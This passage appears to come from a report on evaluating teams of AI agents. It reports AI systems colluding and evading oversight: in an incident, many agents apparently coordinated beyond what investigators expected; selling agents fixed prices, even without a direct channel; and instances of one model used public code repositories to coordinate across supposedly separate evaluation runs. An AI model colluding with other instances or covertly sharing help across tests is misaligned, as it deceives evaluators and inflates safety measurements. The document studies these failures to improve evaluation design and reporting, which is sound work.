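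Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, describes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* how wrong her expectations were. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, one agent had started several subagents, or the evaluation was designed for multiple agents.

The counts are approximate. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because they didn't have time to read the records by hand. They also found such models unreliable at this kind of work. Even if the true numbers were several hundred lower, the group would still be far larger than the teams of five or ten in the Opus 5 system card.

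The incident does not show how efficiently the agents worked together, because nobody compared them with the same number of isolated agents or with one agent given the same total budget. About 58% of the agents joined in, but this figure measures participation, not *u*.

Agents can also coordinate without sending messages. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same kind of product, each told to maximise its own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they soon agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Blocking messages therefore does not ensure that agents act independently if they can see the results of each other's actions.

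Contact between instances can distort a test of a single agent too. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute reported that instances of Claude Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs. An agent that gets help from an earlier run may score higher than it would have alone. Coordinated runs also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. By the formula for correlated votes, 20 runs whose results have a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much evidence as seven independent runs.

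An assessment can deal with this uncertainty by considering two cases, one in which the instances remain separate and one in which they coordinate about as well as the best teams tested. It should also include evidence that the instances were separate, such as a check of their network traffic and shared files, because a rule against communication is weak evidence that none took place.

### What a report on many instances should include

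A useful team test has at least three conditions with the same total budget: one agent, several independent agents, and several coordinated agents. Comparing the first two shows the value of separate attempts, and comparing the last two shows the value of sharing information or dividing the work. All three need the same method for choosing a final answer, because otherwise a difference in results could come from an answer key or a better reviewer. If elapsed time matters, the report should give it separately, measured from the start of the task to delivery of the result.

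Evaluators need to test several team sizes because the useful share can change as agents are added. In the earlier example, tests with 10 and 100 instances would show output per instance falling from 6.8 to 5.6, but wouldn't be enough to predict the much steeper fall at 1,000. A report therefore shouldn't extend a trend far beyond the largest team tested.

Researchers need to test each team size in several runs, because adding agents to a run doesn't make up for having fewer runs. If a team succeeds about half the time, 25 independent runs estimate its success rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points, whether the team has five agents or 500.

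The description of the harness should cover what each agent could see and change, how agents exchanged work, and how the system combined that work. It should give the date and say how many designs the evaluators tried, since the best of ten designs on a small set of tasks may have scored highest by chance. It should also state what people did during the run. If an engineer resolved conflicts or restarted stuck agents, the result reflects the engineer's work as well as the agents'.

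Counts of failures make it possible to estimate the effect of improvements. If a report on the 100 instances gave only the total of 560 useful pieces, a reader couldn't tell whether duplicates or poor fit mattered more. With both rates, the reader can calculate several cases:

| Assumption | Useful pieces |
|---|---|
| Measured rates | 560 |
| Half as many duplicates | 630 |
| Half as many pieces that don't fit | 680 |
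| Both improvements | 765 |
| No duplicates, and every piece fits | 1,000 |

The calculation assumes that one rate can change without affecting the other, but agents that avoid duplicates may take on harder pieces that are less likely to fit. Agents that share tools or lessons might also each make more than 10 pieces a day, so the last row isn't a strict upper limit.

A single figure doesn't show these assumptions, so the evaluator could report 560 as the measured result and 560 to 765 as the range for the near future, along with the evidence that a better harness could halve both rates. If a risk threshold is 700 pieces a day, the measured result is below it but the top of the range is above it, and the decision depends on how likely that improvement is while the model remains in use.
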